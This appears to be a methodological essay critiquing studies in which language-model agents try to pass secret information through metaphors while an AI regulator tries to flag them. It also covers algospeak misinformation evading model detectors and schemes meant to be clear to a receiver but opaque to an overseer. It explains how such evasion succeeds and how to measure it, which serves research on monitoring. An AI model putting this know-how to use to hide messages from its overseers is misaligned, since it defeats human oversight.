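Real models don't usually guess 50 when they have no information about the number. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number 75,600 times, varying the range, language and temperature. When choosing between 1 and 100, GPT-4o-mini most often picked 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. An earlier informal test found the same favourites in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the weaker participant model of 2024. These four numbers are on average about 11 away from 58 and about 23 away from 32, so guessing them would favour 58 slightly more than always guessing 50 does. A receiver inferring a partner's number may behave differently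 from a model picking one at random.

Models' habit of favoring certain answers can be extreme. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that models with downloadable weights assign to each possible answer, which avoids the noise of repeated sampling. Ansari compared 15 pairs of models, each a base model (a raw text predictor) and the chatbot trained from it. The chatbot's choices were less even in every pair. When Ansari supplied the opening of the reply and asked for a number from 1 to 30, the chatbot version of Google's Gemma 3 4B chose 17 with a probability of 0.9996. In a game of guessing a secret number in that range, it would almost always be right without receiving any messages if the secret were 17, and almost never if it were 20.

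Researchers who fix the secret in advance should therefore measure the baseline on the receiver's own model and in the language of the experiment. The 2025 study used Chinese prompts, and Coronado-Blázquez found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, gave more varied numbers in Chinese and French than in English and Russian.

Ansari's results also suggest a way to test Cai and colleagues' explanation of why 58 was easy. The numbers 1 and 100 should be easy to hint at because they are the ends of the range, but they are about as far as possible from 50, and the chatbots in Ansari's study almost never chose the lowest or highest number. Participants should do well with these two secrets if accuracy reflects communication, and badly if it mostly reflects the receiver's default guess.

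The baseline is simpler in games that give no credit for a near miss. If every digit of a password is equally likely and must be in the right position to count, a guessing receiver gets one digit in ten right on average, however it guesses. If the scoring ignored order, two random passwords would share about 30% of their digits. In the 2025 pet trade, a guessing receiver gets about one field in three right. A forum judge who flipped a coin to choose between "for" and "against" would match two of the four participants on average.

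Raw accuracy in the password game and the pet trade is therefore not directly comparable. One remedy is to report how far the receiver has moved from chance towards perfection:

corrected accuracy = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the raw accuracy and *c* the chance baseline. A raw score of 40% becomes 33% in the password game but only 10% in the pet trade. Part of the low accuracy in the password game is simply a lower floor.

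### How much there is to convey

Cai and colleagues argue that accuracy differs between scenarios because the number game demands abstract numerical reasoning, while the pet trade allows rich analogies with the real world. That is plausible, but the scenarios also differ in how much the sender has to convey.

Information theory measures the amount of information in bits. A secret with *N* equally likely values contains log₂ *N* bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. A four-digit password has 10,000 possible values and so contains 13.3 bits. In the pet trade, a sender's two fields have three possible values each, which gives nine combinations, or 3.2 bits. This is slightly less than the 3.3 bits in one digit of the password.

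| Game | Each sender's secret | Bits | Score without a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, 2024 | A number from 1 to 100 | 6.6 | 0.92 for 58 and 0.82 for 32, if the receiver answers 50 and the simple formula applies |
| Pet trade, 2024 (buyer) | One of three animals | 1.6 | 33% |
| Password game, 2025 | Four digits | 13.3 | 10% |
| Pet trade, 2025 | Two fields with three values each | 3.2 | 33% |

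A sender in the 2025 study can send at most five messages per round, so to convey the whole secret it must average 2.7 bits per message in the password game and 0.6 in the pet trade. One good hint can be enough to determine a field in the pet trade but leaves most of a password unknown.

The same arithmetic shows why a vague metaphor can look successful in the number game. Suppose the receiver infers from the seesaw metaphor that the number lies between 40 and 60. That leaves 21 candidates out of 100, so the hint supplies log₂(100/21), or about 2.3, of the 6.6 bits. The receiver still lacks about two-thirds of the information, but any guess in that range will be at most 20 away from the truth and score at least 0.80.

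To find out whether abstractness matters, the researchers would have to vary it while keeping the amount of information constant. They could shrink the password to two symbols with three options each, or give the pet trade four fields with ten options each. If participants still did worse with abstract symbols than with animals and places, abstractness would be a good explanation. In the existing comparison, the password's greater length could account for much of the difference.

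### Secrets that stay the same

In the number game that Cai and colleagues report, the two secrets were 58 and 32 throughout. A participant's record of the dialogue covers only the current round, but its log of flagged passages and its written advice carry over to later rounds, and either could contain the secret.

A participant might hint too openly in the third round, so that the regulator stops the dialogue and the offending passage goes into the log. If the partner's model reads that log before the fourth round, it can learn the number from a message that the regulator caught. The advice could also reveal part of the answer, for example if a participant read a note about making it clearer that the number is above the middle.

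Cai and colleagues report no test for whether agents remember secrets from earlier rounds. They attribute the rising accuracy to better guidance on how to express the information, but such memory would also make accuracy rise. The simplest safeguard is to draw new secrets for every round.

With little extra work, the researchers could also check a setup that has already run with fixed secrets. They could change both numbers halfway through a trial, without warning, and keep everything else the same. Participants who had learned to communicate would do about as well as before. If they had memorised the answers, accuracy would drop, and the wrong answers would cluster around the old numbers.

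The simulated pet trade from 2024 picks the animal at random, but the details of the deal vary with the animal. If the same details always accompany the same animal, a buyer who remembers an earlier parrot purchase already knows when and where to collect the next parrot. Drawing the details independently of the animal would prevent this.

### Items that the rule permits

Cai and colleagues report that scores in the 2024 pet trade were usually zero, three or four. Zero means that neither participant conveyed its information, three means that only the seller did, and four means that both did. The researchers attribute this pattern to the buyer's greater risk of breaking the rule.

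Three of the four marks thus come from items that need no coded language, and the fourth is easy to guess. Suppose the seller's details get through in every completed dialogue, the buyer's hints are useless, and the seller knows the three options and picks one at random. Two-thirds of the completed rounds would score three and one-third would score four. The average would be 3.3 out of 4, or 83%, even though the participants had conveyed nothing that the rule forbids.

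Guessing can therefore create two of the three clusters. Showing that the buyer's metaphors worked requires a separate score for the animal that is clearly above one-third in completed rounds. The share of completed rounds that scored four would be a good substitute, since it nearly equals the animal score when scores of one and two are rare. Cai and colleagues publish the combined count instead.

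The examples suggest that some of the metaphors were understandable. One buyer describes the parrot as a colourful canvas that can produce melodious tunes, which most people would probably connect with a bird before a cat or a lizard. The request for abstract art with "a soft texture and a warm color palette" is less obvious, but a soft texture suggests the cat when there are only three animals to choose from. A receiver choosing from such a short list can succeed with a hint that would be far too vague in an open conversation.

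### Signalling and listening

Researchers who study emergent communication, in which artificial agents develop their own signals, faced a similar difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it has observed or what it does. *Positive listening* means that the messages change the receiving agent's behaviour. An agent can show positive signalling even if its partner ignores its messages.

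They demonstrated this with pairs of agents that learned by trial and error. In each round both agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed from round to round, so it should have been useful to know what the other agent was about to do. To measure signalling, Lowe and colleagues calculated how much an agent's message *m* revealed about its own next action *a*:

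Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))].

The sum runs over all combinations of message and action, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. In the smallest games it was 0.20, which looked like communication. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the partner could see it. The sum was again 0.20, so the agents' original messages still predicted their actions even though their partners never received them.

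This happened because a single neural network produced both the action and the message, so any distinction it learned for choosing actions also showed up in the messages. With separate networks, the value fell to 0.03. Lowe and colleagues also tested listening directly by changing the message in a given game and recording whether the partner chose a different action. The change made practically no difference in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The partner could already get most of the message's information from the payoff table, which both agents could see.

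Correlation between messages and replies can also miss communication that does occur. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always gives the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, so over many games with random payoffs, a given announcement leads to each reply equally often. The average correlation is zero, even though the second agent acts on every announcement. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message while keeping the game fixed.

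Cai and colleagues interpret the seesaw as a hint at 58, which is evidence of signalling because the image seems to depend on the sender's number. The partner's answer in the interview is meant to be evidence of listening. Lowe and colleagues would accept this in a pure referential game, where the agents only send and receive signals, because better results there probably come from better communication. The number and password games are close to this type.

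But their argument depends on the receiver having no other way to find the answer. If the password were random and new in every round, and couldn't leak through memory, digit accuracy well above 10% would be strong evidence that the receiver got the digits from the dialogue. High accuracy is much weaker evidence when the answer is always 58 and the score rewards close guesses.

Success also doesn't show how the receiver understood a message. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of the field, describes agents that learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. The photographs showed about 500 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars. The agents did nearly as well when random visual noise replaced the photographs, so their signals probably compared superficial properties of the two images instead of naming the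 objects. Similarly, a receiver who finds the right number after reading about a seesaw may have used some other feature of the conversation.

### Replacing the message

The direct way to test whether a receiver uses a message is to give the same receiver a different message and see whether its answer changes. Zhang and Emu (2026) designed such a test for agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text, in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* Developers of these systems often report that communication improves results, but the gain could come from the extra computation or from receiving any message, whatever its content.

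Zhang and Emu had one or more agents pass a message to a final agent, which then answered a problem. They kept everything about the receiver the same and compared four situations:

- The receiver gets no message.
- It gets a message about a different problem from the same test, with roughly the same length.
- It gets a message that it has generated itself with the same amount of computation.
- It gets the actual message about the problem in hand.

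They derive five measures from these. One tests for signalling by checking whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer was correct. Two track how far the receiver's predictions shift, one when a message is present and the other when the actual message replaces one about another problem. The last two measure differences in answer accuracy. Accuracy with the actual message minus accuracy with the message about another problem gives the value of the specific content. Accuracy with the actual message minus accuracy with the self-generated one gives the value of having a separate sender.

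The overall effect of communication then splits exactly into two parts:

(actual − none) = (other problem − none) + (actual − other problem).

Zhang and Emu applied this to two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model (about 4 and 8 billion parameters) on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-C). The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

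| Test and model | Actual message, compared with none | Message about another problem, compared with none | Actual message, compared with one about another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-C, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-C, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

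On competition mathematics, more than half of the smaller model's 15-point gain from communication remained when the message was about a different problem, as did nearly all of the larger model's gain. On school arithmetic, communication seemed to have no effect on the smaller model, because a message about another problem made it perform worse and the right content made up most of the loss. The content therefore affected the smaller model's performance, even though the model would have done about as well with no message.

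A separate sender was not always necessary. On school arithmetic, the smaller model scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, which could easily be chance. But on competition mathematics, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own. Since the sender's message also beat no message by 10 points, the model's own message must not have helped on average.

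These experiments are small, with 40 to 100 problems for each model and test, and many of the differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the content effect in the smaller model's competition mathematics runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, and all the intervals for science questions include zero. The method carries over to text messages, though the numbers may not. Zhang and Emu also found that a message could shift the receiver's first predicted word considerably without improving its answers, so a reaction to a message doesn't prove that the receiver understood it.

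### Message swaps in the simulated dialogues

In the password game, the researchers could save a completed dialogue and put the interview question to several fresh copies of the receiver. One copy would see the actual dialogue. The others would each see either no dialogue, a dialogue from a round with a different password, or one the receiver had written by itself. All the copies would keep the same memory from earlier rounds.

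The self-written dialogue has a different role here than in the audit. A model can make progress on a mathematics problem alone, but it can't deduce a random password. If the receiver scores well above 10% after reading only its own text, either the passwords aren't really random or it must have the password from somewhere else, most likely its memory. In the number game, the self-written dialogue would also show whether a few turns about balance and mountains move the model's default guess towards the middle.

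Lowe and colleagues warn that removing a communication channel can make a neural network fail merely because the input is unfamiliar. The copy that sees no dialogue might reply that it can't know the password, and a scorer would mark this as wrong. The baseline would then be too low, and communication would look more effective than it was. The interview should therefore ask for a best guess in every condition.

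A dialogue from another round can mislead the receiver, as the wrong messages misled the smaller model in school arithmetic. If the swapped dialogue hints at 90 when the secret is 40, a receiver that understands it will do worse than one that sees no dialogue. The drop in performance after a swap is good evidence that the receiver uses the dialogue, but it exaggerates how much the real dialogue helped. Measuring that help requires a comparison with no dialogue.

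In a two-way conversation, a swapped transcript also contains the receiver's own earlier messages. If those messages are based on a different secret number from the one the receiver has now, it may detect that something is wrong. The replacement should therefore come from a round in which the receiver had the same number and its partner had a different one.

In the 2024 number game, swapping in a dialogue from another round can't test whether the receiver relies on the dialogue. The partners held 58 and 32 in every round, so the replacement would hint at the same numbers, and a receiver who answered correctly after the swap might still have used those hints.

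## Scoring evasion and accuracy together

Two participants who talk only about the weather will complete every round if the regulator raises no false alarms. In the 2025 pet-trade scenario, they will also get a third of the fields right by guessing. Their evasion score will be perfect and their accuracy will look respectable, even though they have exchanged none of the information they were meant to convey.

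In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw of this kind in τ-bench, a well-known benchmark for AI agents that includes customer-service tasks for an airline. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring accepted an empty reply to them as a success. An agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

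### The round score

Cai and colleagues combine evasion and accuracy in a single score for each round of the 2025 study:

Acc = completed × (Acc_A + Acc_B) / 2.

"Completed" is 1 if the dialogue ran for all five turns and 0 if the regulator stopped it. Acc_A and Acc_B are the shares of the target information that the two participants inferred correctly. The published accuracy curves show the mean of this score over 15 trials, next to curves for the number of turns.

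A flagged round scores zero, so the accuracy curve rises whenever longer dialogues lead to more completed rounds, even if the participants understand each other no better. Suppose two participants in the pet trade always guess, and their chance of passing each check rises from 0.50 to 0.76 during a trial. Their average number of turns rises from about 1.0 to 2.4, their completion rate from 3% to 25%, and their accuracy score from 0.01 to 0.08, even though they have conveyed no information.

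The two curves are therefore not independent evidence. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the curves run parallel mainly because of the zeros, but still interpret the "joint improvement" as a sign that the participants increasingly balance evasion with meaningful communication. Their test of the genetic algorithm has the same problem. Participants with the algorithm eventually did better on both turns and accuracy than those without it, but both gains could reflect the same improvement.

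The curves are more informative where they diverge. Around the 20th round of the password game, DeepSeek V2 had many more turns than gpt-4o-mini but about the same accuracy. Either its longer dialogues still tended to stop before the fifth turn, or it conveyed less in the rounds it completed. In the pet trade, DeepSeek V2's accuracy rose sharply after the 30th round while GPT-4o's fell, and DeepSeek V2 finished ahead. It may have completed more rounds by then or communicated better in the rounds it completed, but the combined score can't show which.

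The combined score also doesn't identify the pair who talk about the weather, who average 0.33 in the pet trade. GPT-4o's turn total suggests that it completed roughly 34% of its rounds there, so even perfect understanding between its participants would give it an average of only 0.34. By the same estimate, the other three models completed fewer than 10% and would score far below 0.33 however well they communicated. In the password game, the weather pair scores 0.10, and GPT-4o could score about 0.12 at most.

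The participants' own feedback has a similar weakness. The genetic algorithm keeps one pool of strategies for avoiding flags and another for expressing information, and it rates each strategy by its past success rate plus a bonus for strategies it has seldom tried. A strategy for avoiding flags succeeds if the regulator detects nothing, whether or not the partner understood. A strategy that led to small talk would therefore rate highly, and only the other pool would push the participants back towards their task.

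### Splitting the score

Since flagged rounds contribute nothing, the average score is the completion rate multiplied by the average accuracy in completed rounds:

average score = *C* × *A*.

Multiplying completion rate by accuracy can give the same score to very different results. A pair that completes 80% of its rounds with an accuracy of 0.30 scores 0.24, as does a pair that completes 30% with an accuracy of 0.80. In the pet trade, the first pair does slightly worse than guessing, while the second conveys most of its information. If the four fields are equally hard and independent of each other, the first pair gets all four right in fewer than 1 of every 100 rounds it starts, and the second in about 12.

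Subtracting the chance baseline *c* separates them. The quantity *C* × (*A* − *c*) is zero for the weather pair, −0.03 for the first pair and 0.14 for the second. In the password game, where guessing yields only 0.10, the same two pairs would score 0.16 and 0.21, so the first pair would be communicating better than chance.

The split also shows where an improvement came from. Between an early stage (1) and a late stage (2) of a trial, the change in the score is exactly

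(*C*₂ − *C*₁) × (*A*₁ + *A*₂)/2 + (*A*₂ − *A*₁) × (*C*₁ + *C*₂)/2.

The first term is the gain from completing more rounds, and the second is the gain from being understood better. If completion rises from 10% to 30% and accuracy in completed rounds rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the score rises from 0.04 to 0.15. Completion accounts for 0.09 of that 0.11 gain. A reader who saw only the accuracy curve, which plots this combined score, would think that communication had nearly quadrupled.

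### Which rounds reach the interview

Accuracy in completed rounds can also mislead, because those rounds may not be representative of all rounds. Suppose that half of the secrets are easy to convey and half are hard. Early in a trial, the participants complete 40% of the rounds with easy secrets, with an accuracy of 0.80, and none of the rounds with hard ones. Later they complete 60% of both kinds, with an accuracy of 0.80 on the easy secrets and 0.40 on the hard ones. Their accuracy in completed rounds has dropped from 0.80 to 0.60, although they have not become worse with either kind of secret and can now sometimes convey hard ones.

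Selection can also make the participants look worse than they are. For a given secret, the regulator probably stops the plainest hints more often, so the surviving dialogues contain the vaguest ones.

Medical statisticians call a closely related problem truncation by death. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, use the example of a trial that measures patients' quality of life after a year. Patients who die have no quality of life to measure. If the treatment affects who survives, the treated and untreated survivors are different kinds of patient, so a treatment that keeps frail people alive could look harmful. Comparing treated and untreated patients among those who would survive either way does reveal a causal effect, but identifying those patients requires strong assumptions because researchers see each patient either with the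 treatment or without it.

Comparing GPT-4o's completed rounds with qwen-turbo's is risky for the same reason, but people who run simulations, unlike doctors, can give every model the same secrets, run each secret many times, and weight all secrets equally in the average. This controls for differences between secrets, but not between hints.

When the regulator flags a dialogue, the researchers could also end the official round as usual but have the program finish the dialogue and hold the interview in a saved copy, where the participants don't learn of the flag. Every round would then have an accuracy score, and the researchers could check directly whether flagged dialogues were clearer than the rest.

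Whether to use that accuracy or a zero depends on the question. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a primer on defining what a medical trial is meant to estimate, describes a patient who stops treatment after one month with a score of 3 and would have reached 9 by the second month. Investigators might record 0 if they count stopping as failure, 3 as the last score during treatment, or an estimate of the 9. The round score of 2025 follows the first approach, which suits measuring what a pair achieves under this regulator. An interview at the moment of the flag would follow the second. The continued copy follows the third and would show how well the partners understand each other when nobody intervenes.

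### Joint success and the trade-off curve

A round is a joint success if the regulator didn't flag it and the participants understood each other correctly. Researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as correct. If both sides must get every field or digit right, the weather pair succeeds by luck in one of 81 rounds in the pet trade and one of 100 million in the password game. Joint success is much harder to reach by luck than partial accuracy, but it gives no credit to a receiver who gets three of four digits right. Researchers should report it in addition to the completion rate and the accuracy above chance in completed rounds.

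Evasion and accuracy also have to be scored together in each round, not averaged separately across rounds. Separate averages have caused problems in research on style transfer (rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning). In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) built a sham system that randomly either copied the original sentence or returned an unrelated one in the target style. The copies scored well on meaning and the unrelated sentences on style. When the researchers averaged style, meaning and fluency separately and then combined the averages, the sham scored 58.9 on a test of formality, just ahead of two real systems with 58.7 and 58.5. When they multiplied the three measures for each sentence before averaging, the sham fell to 7.3 and the real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. Only three of the 23 earlier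 papers they surveyed had measured performance sentence by sentence.

The 2025 round score avoids this error because it combines the two measures within each round. If a study publishes only separate averages for the same set of messages, readers can still calculate limits on the share that was both unflagged and understood. If a share *u* went unflagged and a share *s* was understood, the share that did both is at least *u* + *s* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *u* and *s*. For example, when *u* and *s* are both 50%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

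Even the joint success rate describes only one balance between caution and clarity. The pair with 80% completion and the pair with 30% might use the same model and differ only in how they strike that balance. To compare models fairly, researchers should run each one several times, with instructions that give clarity more or less weight, and plot completion against accuracy. One model is clearly better at the task only if its whole curve lies above the other's. If the curves cross, which model is better depends on the balance between caution and clarity.

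Which pair of agents does better also depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a cautious pair completes 90% of its rounds without being flagged and achieves joint success in 18%, while a bolder pair completes 50% and achieves joint success in 25%. If a flag ends only the current round, as in the simulations, the bolder pair conveys more. If the first flag closes the account, the expected number of joint successes before that happens is 1.8 for the cautious pair and 0.5 for the bolder pair.

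### When most readers lose the meaning

A study of single sentences comes closest to measuring such a curve. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one in seven ways and at five levels, from about 10% to about 50%, producing 700 versions. Seven language models acted both as detectors, judging whether a sentence contained misinformation, and as readers, trying to restore the original words. A sentence counted as understood if the restored version was more than 95% similar to the original.

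For every combination of model and kind of alteration, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from 1 towards 0:

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*α*(*d* − *β*))).

*U* is the share understood at level *d*, *α* determines how steeply it falls, and *β* is the level beyond which most readers no longer understand the meaning. Fillies and colleagues call *β* the point of Majority Understandable Modulation, although in one figure caption they use the same name for the point where most models stop detecting the misinformation. They also fitted this kind of curve to detection.

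The general trend is convincing. As the alterations increased, detection declined significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations and understanding in 33. The thresholds are much less reliable because each curve is fitted to only six points (the five levels and the unaltered sentences). Of the 98 fits, 19 have a negative adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, and 14 of those fit worse than a horizontal line.

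Thirty of the 98 thresholds also lie outside the range the researchers tested. Seventeen detection thresholds are about 5.1 and ten understanding thresholds are exactly 6.0, values that look like upper limits imposed on the fit. Three are below zero, which would mean that most readers had lost the meaning before any words were altered. For one kind of alteration, Fillies and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold as 2.7 in one table and 3.7 in another.

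Some of the fits are poor only because the models still performed well at the highest level, so there was no decline to fit. The result to report in those cases is that the threshold lies somewhere above level 5. But a good fit doesn't prove that the curve has the right shape. In simulations from *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models* (Spiess and Neumeyer, 2010), the evidence favoured the true model by a factor of up to 500, yet its R² differed from that of the wrong models only in the third to fifth decimal place.

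Fillies and colleagues also propose a formula for the trade-off, in which someone spreading misinformation chooses the level of alteration *d* that maximises *U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)), where *D* is the probability of detection. The formula multiplies two averages, so it equals the share of sentences that are both understood and undetected only if understanding and detection are unrelated among the sentences at a given level. They probably are related, because a plainly worded sentence is easier both to read and to detect, and this would make the product too high. With a verdict from every model on every sentence, the researchers could count these sentences directly.

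Their thresholds also cast doubt on how easily a message can be understood without being detected. In 38 of the 49 combinations (35 without the three impossible values), the understanding threshold is lower than the detection threshold. The same model usually became unable to restore the words while it could still identify most of the sentences as misinformation.

That may hold for models but not for people. Fillies and colleagues describe algospeak as language meant to exclude machines but not humans, but their experiment has machines in both roles, so it can't measure human readers' supposed advantage. Restoring words is also different from understanding a sentence. A person can often follow a sentence despite one baffling word, and a model can correct a familiar misspelling without understanding the claim. The researchers acknowledge that they need experiments with human readers to substantiate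 their findings.

### Scores in the game of Taboo

The party game Taboo has the same two requirements. One player describes a word without using it or any of several related words, and another has to guess it. The main difference from the simulations is that Taboo's rule is a list of banned words, which a program can check almost mechanically. A player who succeeds has normally obeyed the rule, but a participant in the simulations may succeed only because the regulator made a mistake.

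Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023), in *clembench*, used Taboo as one of several games for testing the chatbots of the time. The describer had three related words to avoid, and the guesser had three attempts. A game ended early, as "aborted", if a player broke the rules. Most of the models played both roles. The published results for up to 59 words give these rates:

| Describer and guesser | Games not aborted | Word guessed, as a share of those games | Word guessed, as a share of all games |
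|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 | 95% | 86% | 81% |
| Claude 1.3 and Claude 1.3 | 77% | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 66% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 | 69% | 73% | 51% |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 29% | 76% | 22% |
| Vicuna 13B and Vicuna 13B | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The last column shows joint success. Vicuna, a small open model, finished only three games but succeeded in all of them. GPT-3 scores slightly higher than its successor, GPT-3.5, only when aborted games are excluded.

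Among finished games, GPT-4 did better with GPT-3.5 as the guesser than with itself. This may be partly a selection effect, because rare words were generally harder to guess and 45% of this pair's games with rare words aborted, compared with 5% when GPT-4 played both roles. Many games also aborted for reasons unrelated to forbidden words. A describer that forgot to begin with the label "CLUE:" lost the game, so the first column partly measures how well models follow formatting instructions.

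Chalamalasetti and colleagues calculate a model's overall benchmark score by multiplying the average share of games played by the average quality of play. In *clembench-2024* (2024), two models with opposite profiles received nearly the same score. Claude 3 Haiku played 80% of its games with a quality of 28 out of 100, for an overall score of 22.5, while a model based on Llama 2 played 41% with a quality of 52, for a score of 21.5.

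A newer Taboo experiment also includes human players. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two small models with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Only 25% to 34% of the models' descriptions followed the rules when the prompt left out the forbidden words, compared with 72% to 97% when it listed them.

People who read the models' descriptions guessed 31% of the words overall, and between 23% and 38% depending on how the researchers enforced the rule. They guessed 85% of the words that other people had described in writing and 95% of those described aloud. Some of the models' descriptions followed Taboo's rule but didn't help readers guess the word. For example, one model described semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin.

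Candussio and colleagues report compliance and guessing separately, but their figures for human describers still set limits on joint success. Only 82.1% of the spoken descriptions fully complied with the rules, so at most 82.1% could be joint successes. Of the written descriptions, 97.5% complied and people guessed 85%, so at least 82.5% were joint successes. Surprisingly, the written descriptions did slightly better on joint success, although the spoken ones were easier to guess. With about 40 descriptions of each kind, a gap this small could be due to chance, and the speakers had the advantage of refining their descriptions as they went.

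The two models guessed far less accurately than the people did. Even with ten guesses, Gemma identified only 25% of the written descriptions and 10% of the spoken ones, and gpt-oss-20b identified almost none. The models also did better on the written descriptions, whereas people did better on the spoken ones. A study that used only models as readers could therefore be wrong about which kind of description is easier for people to identify, as well as how often they identify each kind.

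The scoring method probably exaggerates this gap. Candussio and colleagues checked whether the first fragment of the target word was among the most likely continuations, rather than letting the models answer freely. In one set, 17.5% of the descriptions contained the target word, yet neither model ever ranked it first. The models may have treated words in the description as unlikely answers, or they may have been about to start their reply with another word.

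## Whether a message is hidden or only went unflagged

A message can get past a regulator because no outsider could work out what it means, or because the regulator could have worked it out but didn't flag it. In the 2025 pet trade, for example, a buyer writes about a "tropical chatterbird" with brilliant plumage. Anyone who has to choose between a parrot, a lizard and a cat will pick the parrot. If the regulator lets that sentence through, the message has gone unflagged but was hardly hidden. If two people had privately agreed that some ordinary word would stand for the cat, they would be much better protected, because an outsider could read their conversation closely and still not identify the animal.

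To expose a hidden message, a moderator would need to have access to the participants' memory or watch what they do next. A better regulator or a clearer rule would not expose it.

A message counts as hidden only if the receiver understands it. In one password dialogue from 2025, a participant hints at the password's four digits by describing a phase of the moon and the colour of autumn leaves. An outsider would struggle to work out the digits from that, but the partner may have struggled too, since accuracy in the password game was low.

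Telling a hidden message from one that only went unflagged requires an outside reader, a model or person who sees the messages but not the participants' private memory and has to infer the target information. Completion rates and transmission accuracy can't separate the two cases. Neither can message swaps like those of Zhang and Emu, which test whether the receiver uses a message but not whether anyone else could. The judges in the 2024 forum served roughly as outside readers. In the password game and the pet trade, Cai and colleagues had people rate how clear the dialogues were, but didn't ask them to name the password or the pet.

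### Why an outsider should understand

There is a simple argument that the simulated messages mostly went unflagged and were not hidden:

1. The participants start with no shared secret. Nobody gives them a code, and they can't confer in private.
2. Researchers can give an outside reader the same model, the same background information and the same messages as the receiver.
3. A model's answer depends only on the model, the text it receives and chance. The outside reader should therefore infer, on average, what the receiver infers.

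The argument is stronger for these simulations than for models that learn by training, because neither study changes the participants' underlying models. Whatever the participants learn over many rounds exists only as text in their memory, which researchers can read and copy. The dialogues also look readable. In 2024, Cai and colleagues observed that the agents kept to normal human language, and in 2025 they found that agents rarely produced specialised code words.

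But the receiver could still have advantages over the regulator or an outside reader. It has a private memory and the information that its partner is trying to convey something. It may also share associations with a partner that runs on the same model, and it may be the more capable model.

**Private memory.** The premise about shared secrets holds only at the start. In the 2025 study, the participants keep their memory of earlier rounds during the interview, and after each completed round the sender learns what its partner guessed. The sender can then repeat the kinds of hint that worked, and over 50 rounds the pair might develop a private convention.

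Several details make this less likely. The prompts ask for strategies that can be reused in other contexts, which discourages a list of code words. The target information changes at random every round. In the published prompt excerpts, the sender sees the receiver's guess, but the receiver doesn't see the correct answer, so it would have little basis for revising its interpretation. The sender would mostly learn how this model tends to read hints, and an outside reader running on the same model would read them in much the same way.

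Still, both participants learn from the same conversations, so their strategies could converge. If both came to favour seasonal imagery, for example, each might recognise it more quickly in the other. Each participant also knows its own secret, so it could learn more than an outsider from a comparison between the two secrets.

The receiver knows what kind of information to look for, and the regulator doesn't. This can make a large difference, but it isn't a secret that only the receiver could have. A moderator who suspects an animal sale can also ask which animal it involves. Even when the regulator doesn't flag a dialogue, its model might have answered that question correctly if asked.

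Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, made a comparison that helps to separate background knowledge from a shared secret. A sender described one of ten images, and a receiver had to pick it out. The researchers told the sender to be clear to the receiver but opaque to an uninformed overseer. Some receivers got a copy of the sender's scheme for describing the images. Others had to devise a scheme of their own from the same images. The overseer also tried to identify the image, but it read the description as ordinary language. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the roles, they identified the right image this often:

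| Images | Receiver with the sender's scheme | Receiver with only its own scheme | Uninformed overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| Geometric objects | 85% | 56% | 25% |

Guessing would give 10%. The receivers that devised their own scheme were in effect well-informed outsiders, because they had the same model, images and general task as the sender but had never seen its scheme. On the flags, they scored 18 points higher than the uninformed overseer, an advantage that came from background anyone could have supplied. The receivers with a copy of the scheme scored another 27 points higher, and that gain depended on private information.

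The participants in the simulated dialogues are like the receivers without a copy, because each has its own strategies and doesn't show them to its partner. An outside reader with the same background should therefore do about as well as the receiver, at least until their memories diverge.

Two copies of a model may connect the same image with the same idea even if they have never communicated. In Carmeli and colleagues' experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL identified 94% of GPT-4o's flags when it was given the scheme, almost as many as GPT-4o did. Without the scheme, it identified 43%, compared with GPT-4o's 71%. Qwen2-VL could evidently apply the scheme but was worse than GPT-4o at anticipating it.

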